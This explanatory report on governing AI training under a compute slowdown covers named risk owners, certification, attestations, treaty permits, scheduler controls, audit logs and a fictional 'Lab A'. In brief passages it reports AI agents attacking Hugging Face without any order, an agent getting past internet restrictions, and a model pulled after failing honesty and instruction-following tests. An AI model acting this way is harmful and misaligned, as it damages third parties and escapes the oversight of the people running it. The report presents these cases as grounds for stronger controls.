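Anthropic comes closest to naming an owner. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for implementing it. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, ensures that the policy has enough resources and decides how to interpret it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

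Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

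The board and the Trust must approve the report if a major part of the case for proceeding is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, treats this as a special case. It could become the usual case in a close race, because a company can nearly always argue that its rivals would create the danger anyway. But the two people who decide whether to proceed also oversee the argument for proceeding, which gives them some influence over whether they need anyone's approval.

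Anthropic assigns some of the checking to people other than the officer. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to an executive who does not work under the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct go to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review can catch lapses such as one from the policy's first year, when staff finished a round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026), but it does not cover whether a decision to go ahead was wise. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

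Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a committee of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendations. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI's announcement of the framework, the group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework who made a particular decision.

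The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, formed in May 2024, oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). It became more powerful in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, says the most important concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The committee can also halt a release. A slowdown agreement would require somebody with the same power over training, which can finish months before a release. These arrangements could soon change, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

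Google DeepMind relies on councils of executives. Under its February 2025 framework, the response plan for a model nearing a dangerous level of capability would go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Its examples were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google compliance council. An inspector would have to find out which body had handled a given model. DeepMind's chief executive reports to Google's, who can presumably overrule the two DeepMind councils.

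Chinese developers publish less about this. METR's list includes none of them, although the Beijing company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, set up a technology ethics committee in 2022 and recruited outside advisers. China's research ethics measures require such a committee to have at least seven members, including some from outside the company. Like OpenAI's document, the measures hold the company responsible for the review rather than an individual. Chinese companies would still be familiar with personal responsibility, because China's Cybersecurity Law makes network operators appoint a person in charge of security and lets officials fine the managers directly responsible for a breach.

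### The European code's division of responsibility

Under the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, companies should define who is responsible for risk at every level of the organisation. The table compares the Code's allocation of responsibility with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Role | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Executives who run research or product development, and managers under them | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Chief executive or a delegate |
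| Checker | An executive with no research or product duties, and internal or outside auditors | Yearly outside review of procedures, and outside review of some risk reports | Safety Advisory Group, which gives advice |
| Board | A board committee or another independent body | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee, and the board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes |

The Code makes the executive whose work creates a risk the owner of that risk, because nobody else has as much power to change the work. That executive also wants the work to continue, so the Code gives the monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. A chief science officer who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits the Code's idea of an owner. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches, which is closer to the monitor's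 job, so the role combines duties that the Code would separate.

The Code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money and computing power. But it lets each company fit the roles to its own structure, which is a weakness for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary the Code requires, names no responsible executive and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail. The EU's AI Office could ask OpenAI for more, but other governments in a slowdown agreement would have only the summary.

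### Certification by chief executives

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign every quarterly and annual report and certify that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. Section 906 requires a further certificate and makes it a crime to sign it knowing that the report breaks the rules. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the signer acted wilfully.

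The signature is meant to make it harder for executives to use ignorance as an excuse. Many executives responded by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements, which created a chain of named people down to those who handled the figures.

The evidence of its effects is mixed. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, denied knowing about a fraud of more than $2 billion. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Investors did not seem to learn much from the signatures either. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no detectable market reaction when executives of large companies first certified their accounts in the summer of 2002. But Hirtle (2006) found that share prices rose at bank holding companies that certified, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts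 harder to judge. AI companies' training records are even harder to judge, so outsiders might learn something from a certificate from Lab A.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often changed real business decisions, such as by cutting research budgets, to reach profit targets. The Act also brought tougher audits, so executives' signatures may not be the only cause of the decline. A compute ceiling could lead to a similar shift in methods. A chief executive who must certify the number of training FLOP has reason to keep the number accurate, but also to move work into a category that does not count towards the ceiling.

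### Senior managers in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators must approve senior managers before a bank appoints them. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how the statements fit together, so a regulator can quickly find who answers for an area such as outsourcing.

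If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before the regime began.

Regulators have completed few cases. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check whether the main supplier was ready. TSB had already paid £48.65 million.

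A small number of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators rarely succeed. In a 2020 Prudential Regulation Authority review, most firms reported better behaviour, but they have an obvious reason to praise their regulator's scheme. The best-supported benefit is the modest one that regulators now know whom to ask.

For Lab A, the British model has an advantage over a quarterly certificate because a statement of responsibilities would already have named the person who should have stopped a 117-day training run. The certificate would be signed after the run had started, and possibly after it had finished. The statement and the certificate also work together, because a person who has to sign every quarter has a reason to ask questions earlier.

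### Statements from five employees

One executive may not know about a breach, or may be hiding it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that AI companies periodically submit attestations, which are signed statements, from five or more independent employees in different divisions, stating that no prohibited research is active or planned. Scher, who also worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, uses Sarbanes-Oxley as a model for attestations by executives.

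He considers the measure cheap and easy to introduce but thinks it "would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary". He informally ranks it sixth among twelve ways to monitor declared organisations, below automated code review and full-time on-site auditors.

A calculation shows why he is probably right. If each of five signatories independently has a 30 percent chance of having noticed a forbidden training run, the chance that at least one noticed is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. If Lab A confines the run to a small group and each signatory's chance falls to 2 percent, the chance that at least one noticed falls to about 10 percent. If Lab A also picks the signatories, it can pick five people who know nothing about the run and will sign honestly.

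The authority should therefore choose the signatories, and change them each time. Signatories also need to understand the rule, and Scher notes that educating researchers would make attestations stronger. An employee who has noticed a possible violation must be willing to refuse to sign, which depends partly on how well the law protects whistleblowers. Even then, attestations suit a company that mostly obeys the law but may have a careless department. Scher places established AI developers in roughly that category. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also includes employee attestation among its protocols.

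### Objections to naming one person

The most common complaint is that a named owner becomes a scapegoat. Critics could read the TSB case this way, since the bank's board had also approved the move to the new system. The risk is real when the law punishes the owner for any breach, but it is smaller under a reasonable-steps test if the owner can show what they asked for and who refused it. Having the chief executive sign as well makes it harder to push the blame downwards. But a frightened owner may refuse every doubtful request, including safety experiments, and some capable people will not take the job.

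An owner may also have responsibility but no power over the chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of future AI systems. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Controls can also use a lot of computing power. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent overhead. An owner who has to ask the research department for that much capacity will often be refused.

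The technology to give an owner this power exists. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The owner also needs the authority to make that decision without asking the head of the project.

Pay is harder to fix. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that. Pay can discourage an owner from stopping a run whatever the company's culture. Suppose Lab A's owner has no bonus for meeting a release date but holds $20 million of the lab's shares. If a delay would cut the share price by 5 percent, stopping the run costs the owner $1 million. British rules make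 large banks defer part of senior managers' bonuses for years so that the bank can take the money back if problems emerge. Lab A could do the same with shares, although the owner would still gain if the company did well. It is more realistic to accept that the owner will have some conflict of interest and to make sure that the checker doesn't.

A newer problem is that AI agents can start work that no person ordered. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, for example, so nobody could be held responsible for giving the order. The owner of a control answers for its failure, whoever or whatever caused it, so ownership becomes more useful as agents do more of the work. Lab A also needs to connect each job to a person. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a similar rule at OpenAI, where every research job in which agents run must be linked to a safety case, a documented argument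 that the work is safe enough, which somebody has to approve.

Small jobs could still go unreviewed. An agent could request a thousand runs of 9×10^21 FLOP on the same model, each just below the 10^22 FLOP at which Lab A requires a person's decision. Together they would use 9×10^24 FLOP, nearly enough for the model to need the authority's approval. Lab A has to add up such runs and give the total to a person who has time to review it.

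### Lab A's third control: the named people

The people in Lab A's third entry are as fictional as the company:

- The owner is Joan Whitlock, vice-president for computing, who reports to the chief executive. She answers for every model's FLOP total and can refuse or stop any training run on chips that Lab A owns or rents. The chief executive can overrule her only in writing, with a copy to the board committee and the national authority. Nobody at Lab A can overrule her when the ceiling trigger applies.
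- The deputy is Peter Amsel, head of cluster operations. He has her full powers whenever she is unreachable for an hour, and he may not work on any model whose run he is judging.
- The checker is Ines Rocha, head of internal audit. She can read every job log, question any employee and go to the authority without permission. She cannot approve a run. She holds no Lab A shares, and only the board committee can set her pay or dismiss her.
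- Every training job carries the name of an employee, including jobs that agents start. Agents' runs on the same model count together towards the 10^22 FLOP limit.
- Each quarter Whitlock and the chief executive sign an attestation of the totals. So do five employees whom the authority selects from different divisions.
- Lab A gives the authority a statement of these responsibilities and reports any change before it takes effect. A post may not stay empty for more than 14 days. If it does, no new run above 10^25 FLOP may start.

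Lab A chose its head of computing, Whitlock, as the named owner instead of its head of safety because Whitlock controls the chips. She has a reason to be lenient, since research leaders are her internal customers and will complain if their projects wait. When the leader of the reinforcement learning project argues that only 6×10^24 of the 3×10^25 FLOP should count, Whitlock has to sign for one of the two totals. Rocha then recalculates the total from the logs, and neither the project leader nor Whitlock has any say over Rocha's pay.

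## Approving, changing and stopping a training run

Joan Whitlock can refuse any training run on Lab A's chips, but the implementing law bars her from approving one above 10^25 FLOP without the national authority's written permission. Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes how this permission could work. It covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, far smaller than Lab A's, but most of its steps would also work under a higher ceiling.

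### The steps in the draft treaty

Before a run starts, the developer's government must report it to the treaty's technical body. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Lab A would need to freeze the code it plans to use and give it a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a line. Otherwise Lab A could run a different program from the one the reviewers approved.

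The data are harder to review because Lab A's first run uses about 13 trillion tokens, which would take one person some 74,000 years to read without a break. Reviewers can only take samples and run automated searches, so Lab A has to build a secure place where they can do both. The draft requires a log of who looked at what and protection against copying, and the technical body may refuse a run if reviewers' access is inadequate.

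This step works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run. Before the run, Lab A could hand over only the tasks and the programs that score the model's attempts. Reviewers should look at these closely, since the scoring determines what the model learns to do.

Runs of this size may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains, so Lab A would have to link each part of its training program to an entry on the list. Scher explains that somebody who had developed a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster would still want a large, monitored data centre for the full run, where reviewers could spot the method. An AI system could read the code first and report only possible violations, which would keep most trade secrets from the inspectors. But the inspectors would have to make sure that it reviewed the right code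 every time and that nobody had tricked it. The list would also delay useful ideas, because new ways to make models more honest would have to be listed before use, just like new ways to make them more capable.

Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the training site, must then approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or ask for changes, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's run in Texas, and an American official could stop a Chinese company's run in Hangzhou. Article IV does not limit the grounds for refusal. A country that had fallen behind could invent a technical objection, and the other could respond by refusing that country's runs. The threat of retaliation might restrain both countries while each had many requests pending, but it would do little to restrain a country with few runs to lose. Limiting the foreign inspector to a few questions,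 such as the FLOP total and the techniques used, would reduce the problem.

Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, though they will remember some of what they read. In Lab A's case, only the national authority signs, which protects the company's secrets better but requires the other parties to trust that authority.

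Once training begins, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during the run. Tests on a checkpoint can reveal a dangerous ability weeks before the run ends. Lab A already saves checkpoints so it can recover from hardware failures. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of its trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sending checkpoints to the technical body's offices would create more copies that could be stolen, so Lab A would have to add a place on site where outsiders could test them.

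If monitoring reveals "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause the run, or a class of runs, until it considers them safe. "Worrisome" is as vague as any term in the White House accord, but here an official body has the authority to interpret it. A government that discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the technical body agrees.

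### A scheduler that checks for permission

These controls don't work if an engineer can start a run without permission, so Lab A's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, checks every request for a training job. Each request must include the model's name, the code's fingerprint, the planned FLOP and a permit. The authority signs permits electronically so that Lab A cannot write its own. The scheduler adds the planned FLOP to the model's total, compares the fingerprint with the approved one and checks how much of the permit remains. If any check fails, the job does not start. The scheduler also counts FLOP during the run, and when the permit runs out it saves a checkpoint and stops the job.

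If the scheduler cannot reach the permit records, Lab A starts no new large runs, but runs already under way continue under the permit details the scheduler has stored. Engineers can bypass this rule only with the consent of two people, one of whom must be Whitlock or her deputy, Peter Amsel, and Lab A reports each bypass to the authority. They cannot use the bypass for a run that needs a permit and has none, because that would defeat the control.

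False labels are a harder problem, because an engineer could describe a training job as customer service. Most of the compute in Lab A's reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and on the chips this looks much like answering customers' questions. The scheduler therefore also has to track where the output goes and count the compute as training if a training job can read that output.

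### Changes after approval

Large training runs rarely go to plan. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, Lab A's 20,000 chips would have about 1,200 interruptions in 117 days, or about ten a day. Requiring Lab A to get fresh permission after each one would make the run impractical.

Under the draft treaty, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the company reports each one when it makes it. The draft does not define "small", so Lab A's permit has to. Lab A may replace a broken chip or restart from a checkpoint without telling anyone. It may adjust certain settings within a stated range, or drop a faulty batch of data, if it reports the change within a day. A new source of data, a new technique, new tools for the model or more compute requires an amended permit.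 Reviewers should compare every change with the plan they originally approved, because 50 small changes can add up to a different run.

The permit also needs to cover repeated work. Lab A's chips perform about 6.8×10^23 FLOP a day. If corrupted data forced Lab A to go back ten days, it would repeat 6.8×10^24 FLOP, and a permit for exactly 8×10^25 FLOP would run out before the model was finished. A 5 percent margin would cover nearly six days of repeated work. Lab A would have to request approval again to repeat more than that, which seems reasonable, since a company that had to discard ten days of training should probably explain why.

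### When the reviewer does not answer

The draft requires explicit written approval and sets no deadline for it, so a request that gets no reply is not approved. But it lets the technical body create a presumption of approval for runs in areas that body considers safe, such as medical technology.

Many other permit systems use deemed approval, in which an application is approved if the regulator does not respond by a deadline. Under US drug rules, a company may start a clinical trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This protects applicants from slow regulators, but how well a regulator screens applications then depends on how many staff it has.

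Suppose an authority has ten reviewers who each work 220 days a year, and each review takes one reviewer 40 days. The authority can finish 55 reviews a year, so if companies send 80 requests a year, 25 are left over. Under deemed approval, where a request is approved if the authority doesn't answer in time, those 25 runs go ahead without a full review. If runs need explicit approval, the 25 requests join a queue, and after two years a new request waits about 11 months. A government could therefore loosen the first system or tighten the second by cutting the authority's budget, without changing the treaty.

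Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former member of the White House staff, describes a system for approving model releases, rather than training runs, that lacked published criteria and enough experts. It argues that the administration itself did not know what safety standard it would accept, so it would refuse every company that asked to release a powerful model. Much of the staff of the government's AI testing centre was reportedly under a stop-work order at the time. Supporters of a slowdown might welcome such an accidental halt, but companies and courts would have good reason to see it as arbitrary.

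Runs near the ceiling should need explicit approval before they start, because a mistaken approval may create a model that nobody can recall. To protect Lab A against delay, the implementing law could set a date after which it may ask a court to order a decision. American courts can already do this when an agency has unreasonably delayed a decision, without telling the agency what to decide. Smaller runs could be treated as approved if the authority does not respond in time, provided it can still stop them later. The drug rules are a useful precedent here too, since a trial can start if the FDA does not respond, but after a hold the company must wait for the FDA's permission to resume.

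### Reviewing research plans

The approval threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover the small experiments that produce new methods. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the computing capacity of eight H100s.

Scher suggests that AI developers register research plans with the authorities before starting work. The authorities could automate much of the screening, making it far faster than reviews of clinical trials or human-subjects research. He thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make excuses harder, because a forbidden project could go ahead only if the authority made an error or someone chose not to register it.

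The weakness of registration is that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, as the American pause on virus experiments showed. A plan to "make training more stable" might end up halving the compute a model needs. Registration would be excessive for Lab A, whose clause limits only the size of models, but it would be hard to do without under a treaty that also restricts research, such as Scher and colleagues' draft.

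### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case addresses whether a training run is safe enough, whereas a compute permit covers only whether it is small enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases have been used in safety-critical industries and defines them as arguments about deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers also explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning it.

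In May 2026, the risk process in OpenAI's governance framework applied to models used externally and, in some cases, to those used internally. Four months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

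*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the proposal would work. The training team makes a case for how it will keep the model's behaviour within bounds, and how it will contain and monitor the model. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

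This approval process is demanding, and the dissent report is its best feature because it gives one person the job of finding reasons to stop. But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Lab A's first run, which is pretraining, would need no safety case, while the much smaller reinforcement learning run would. That makes sense for safety, since a model in reinforcement learning may use tools and affect other systems, but a compute ceiling has to cover both runs.

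OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledged that this slowed its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear who decides when the group does not. Four outside organisations have begun to examine OpenAI's training, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers their access weaker than Altman had promised.

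To enforce a slowdown, Lab A should keep the safety case separate from the compute permit. If companies could get extra FLOP by writing a convincing safety case, the compute ceiling would become negotiable, and those with the most persuasive ones would get the most compute.

### How the pauses of 2026 worked

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back planned training. Their pauses are the best recent evidence of what stopping a run involves.

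| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by job | Each job met new security controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The attack, and early test results for a model called Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
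| OpenAI, to 28 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Training of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced | More safeguards |
| Anthropic, winter | An experiment in pacing | The start of pretraining for its next model | Six weeks | A later start date |

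Only one of these pauses had a trigger written down beforehand. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, and its framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. The government had no part in the decision, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

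OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if model capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's post does not name the person who ordered the pause.

By contrast, Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. On 31 August, however, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says its later delay to pretraining was unrelated to any safety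 incident.

The exemptions were wide. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and used them to test its safeguards. It also moved safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments first. Both choices were sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a small run was testing a safeguard or preparing for the next large one. The September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release because it had performed poorly on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal.

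OpenAI wrote the restart conditions during the pause and decided itself when it had met them. The largest run resumed on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Less than a month later, an agent found another gap in OpenAI's restrictions, and the company paused again. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The second incident is a good reason to have someone outside the company confirm that a problem has been fixed, though it does not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because new safeguards can fail in ways nobody foresaw.

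OpenAI did improve its rule for urgent alerts. In August, staff were "expected to pause" the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, so a missed alert no longer leaves it running.

These pauses show that a large company can stop selected runs, continue others and restart them one at a time. They provide little evidence of how a company would respond if an outside authority ordered a pause, or if the pause lasted a year.

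### Emergencies and the cost of delay

Nobody should need permission to stop a run. It is harder to write rules for starting one urgently. Suppose Lab A discovers that a model already in use helps people break into hospital networks, and that the model needs more training before it will refuse. A 45-day review of that training would leave hospitals exposed unless Lab A switched the model off in the meantime.

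The draft treaty provides no emergency route for training, though the technical body can exempt activities such as safety evaluations. It is more flexible about moving AI chips. A government normally gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval, but it may move chips at once for safety or security reasons if it reports the move as soon as practicable, and the technical body checks afterwards. Similarly, the American drug rules let a company change a trial immediately to remove an apparent hazard to patients and tell the FDA afterwards.

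An emergency exception for training needs a size limit, or companies will overuse it. A limit of 1% of pretraining compute would cover typical fine-tuning. For Lab A's first run, that is 8×10^23 FLOP, or about 28 hours on its 20,000 chips, which is enough to fix many faults but too little to hide a major upgrade. Compute used under the exception should still count towards the model's total, so that companies cannot use it to exceed the ceiling.

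The cost of waiting depends on what the chips do in the meantime. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Lab A's 20,000 H100s cost $960,000 a day. If they stood idle during a 45-day review, Lab A would lose about $43 million, more than a third of the cost of the run. A well-organised company would apply while the chips were still running other work, or use them to serve customers during the review. If Lab A saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping a run partway through would lose at most an hour of computing, worth $40,000.

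The real pauses involved larger systems. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips most companies use for AI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Keeping 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, though OpenAI surely found other work for many of its chips. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing power used just to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

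New safeguards need compute for as long as they operate. Lab A uses 2.4×10^25 FLOP to generate attempts in its reinforcement learning. If monitoring added 20 percent to that, as at OpenAI, Lab A would need an extra 4.8×10^24 FLOP, or a week on its 20,000 chips. This extra compute would count towards the ceiling if Lab A used the monitoring results to penalise the model during training, but not if it only monitored the model.

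Losing ground to a competitor can harm a company more than any of this. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, since it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI now wants common standards requiring companies to show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability level. Its proposal leaves open who would enforce them. A compulsory approval gate would remove much of the disadvantage, but only if the authority took about the same time to review each company's application, since a two-month difference could matter more than the ceiling itself.

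### Lab A's fourth control: the approval gate

The fourth entry in Lab A's invented list reads:

- The scheduler starts no training job that would take or keep a model's total above 10^25 FLOP without a permit from the national authority. The permit covers one model, one version of the code and a maximum number of FLOP.
- The authority has 45 days to decide on a complete application. Silence means no. After 45 days Lab A may ask a court to order a decision.
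- Lab A may make the small changes listed in the permit. Any other change needs an amended permit.
- Whitlock, Amsel and the authority can each stop any run. The scheduler also stops a run if nobody acknowledges a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.
- To restart a run after a safety stop, Lab A gives the authority a written account of the cause and the repair. Ines Rocha, the head of internal audit, confirms that Lab A has made the repair, and the authority agrees in writing. Silence never permits a restart.
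- In an emergency Lab A may retrain a model that is already in use with up to 1 percent of its pretraining compute. It tells the authority before starting and files a full report within three days. It may do this twice a year for each model, and never above the ceiling.

Suppose the treaty's first year begins on 1 January. The authority approves Lab A's first run with a 5 percent margin, so the permit's limit is 8.4×10^25 FLOP. The run starts on 1 March and, at 40 percent utilisation, finishes 117 days later, in late June.

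Lab A's research leader wants to begin the reinforcement learning on 1 October. At the same speed it would take 44 days, and the model's total would pass the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on the thirtieth day. Whitlock refuses the plan without sending it to the authority, which has no power to approve it. Lab A could cut the run by a third, but that would bring the total exactly to the ceiling and leave no margin for error. It could also delay the start until 3 December, so that the total would be just under the ceiling when the ceiling doubles on 1 January.

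The authority approves the December start on condition that the scheduler enforces the old ceiling until midnight on 31 December. The chips run at 45 percent utilisation instead of 40, so the total reaches the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP around 29 December. The scheduler then saves a checkpoint and stops the run for three days.

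## Audit records and inspection

An inspector who first visits Lab A in March has to use records to reconstruct what happened when the scheduler stopped the reinforcement learning run on 29 December, and Lab A made nearly all of those records.

### What the record has to contain

An outsider should be able to tell from the record who made each decision, what they knew at the time, and whether the machines then operated as instructed.

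| Item | What it should show | Lab A's reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked, when, and for which model | The research leader's plan to start on 1 October, and a later plan to start on 3 December |
| Compute estimate | The planned FLOP and how staff calculated them | 3×10^25 FLOP, including the model's attempts at tasks |
| Approval | The permit, who signed it, and any conditions | A permit for the December start, with the old ceiling in force until midnight on 31 December |
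| Code version | The fingerprint of the code that ran | The same fingerprint as on the permit |
| Chips used | Which chips ran the job, and for how long | 20,000 H100s for 26 days before the stop |
| Changes | What changed, when, and who allowed it | Utilisation of 45 percent instead of the planned 40 |
| Stop orders | Who or what stopped the job, and why it restarted | A stop by the scheduler at the ceiling, and a restart when the ceiling doubled |
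| Exceptions | Any use of the bypass or the emergency rule | None |

Every entry for a model needs to use the same name so that an inspector can connect the reinforcement learning with the first run. Lab A should also keep the requests it refused. Joan Whitlock's refusal of the October plan is some evidence that the approval gate works, and an inspector can check whether anyone later submitted the same work under another name.

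### Making changes to the log visible

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. But Lab A owns the computers that hold the log, so it could replace the whole file. Cryptographic hashes make such a replacement detectable.

A hash is the kind of fingerprint Lab A already uses for its training code. A standard program produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If Lab A altered the entry for 29 December, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Lab A would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change.

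Lab A could rewrite its log and recompute the hashes in seconds, so the scheduler sends the latest hash to the national authority every midnight. A rewritten log would not match the hashes the authority already holds. Lab A could still keep two logs and show a different one to each inspector, unless all the inspectors receive the same hash.

A hash reveals nothing useful about the entries it was computed from, so Lab A can commit to a record without disclosing it, and other governments can hold the hashes without learning any secrets. Scher mentions a similar arrangement, in which a company keeps a signed ledger of its software code for inspectors to audit later.

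Hashes cannot show whether a record was accurate when it was entered. If an engineer enters a false figure, the hash chain will preserve it. Hashes also cannot reveal a run that nobody recorded.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A run left out of the records still uses chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets others check it, and then shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation.

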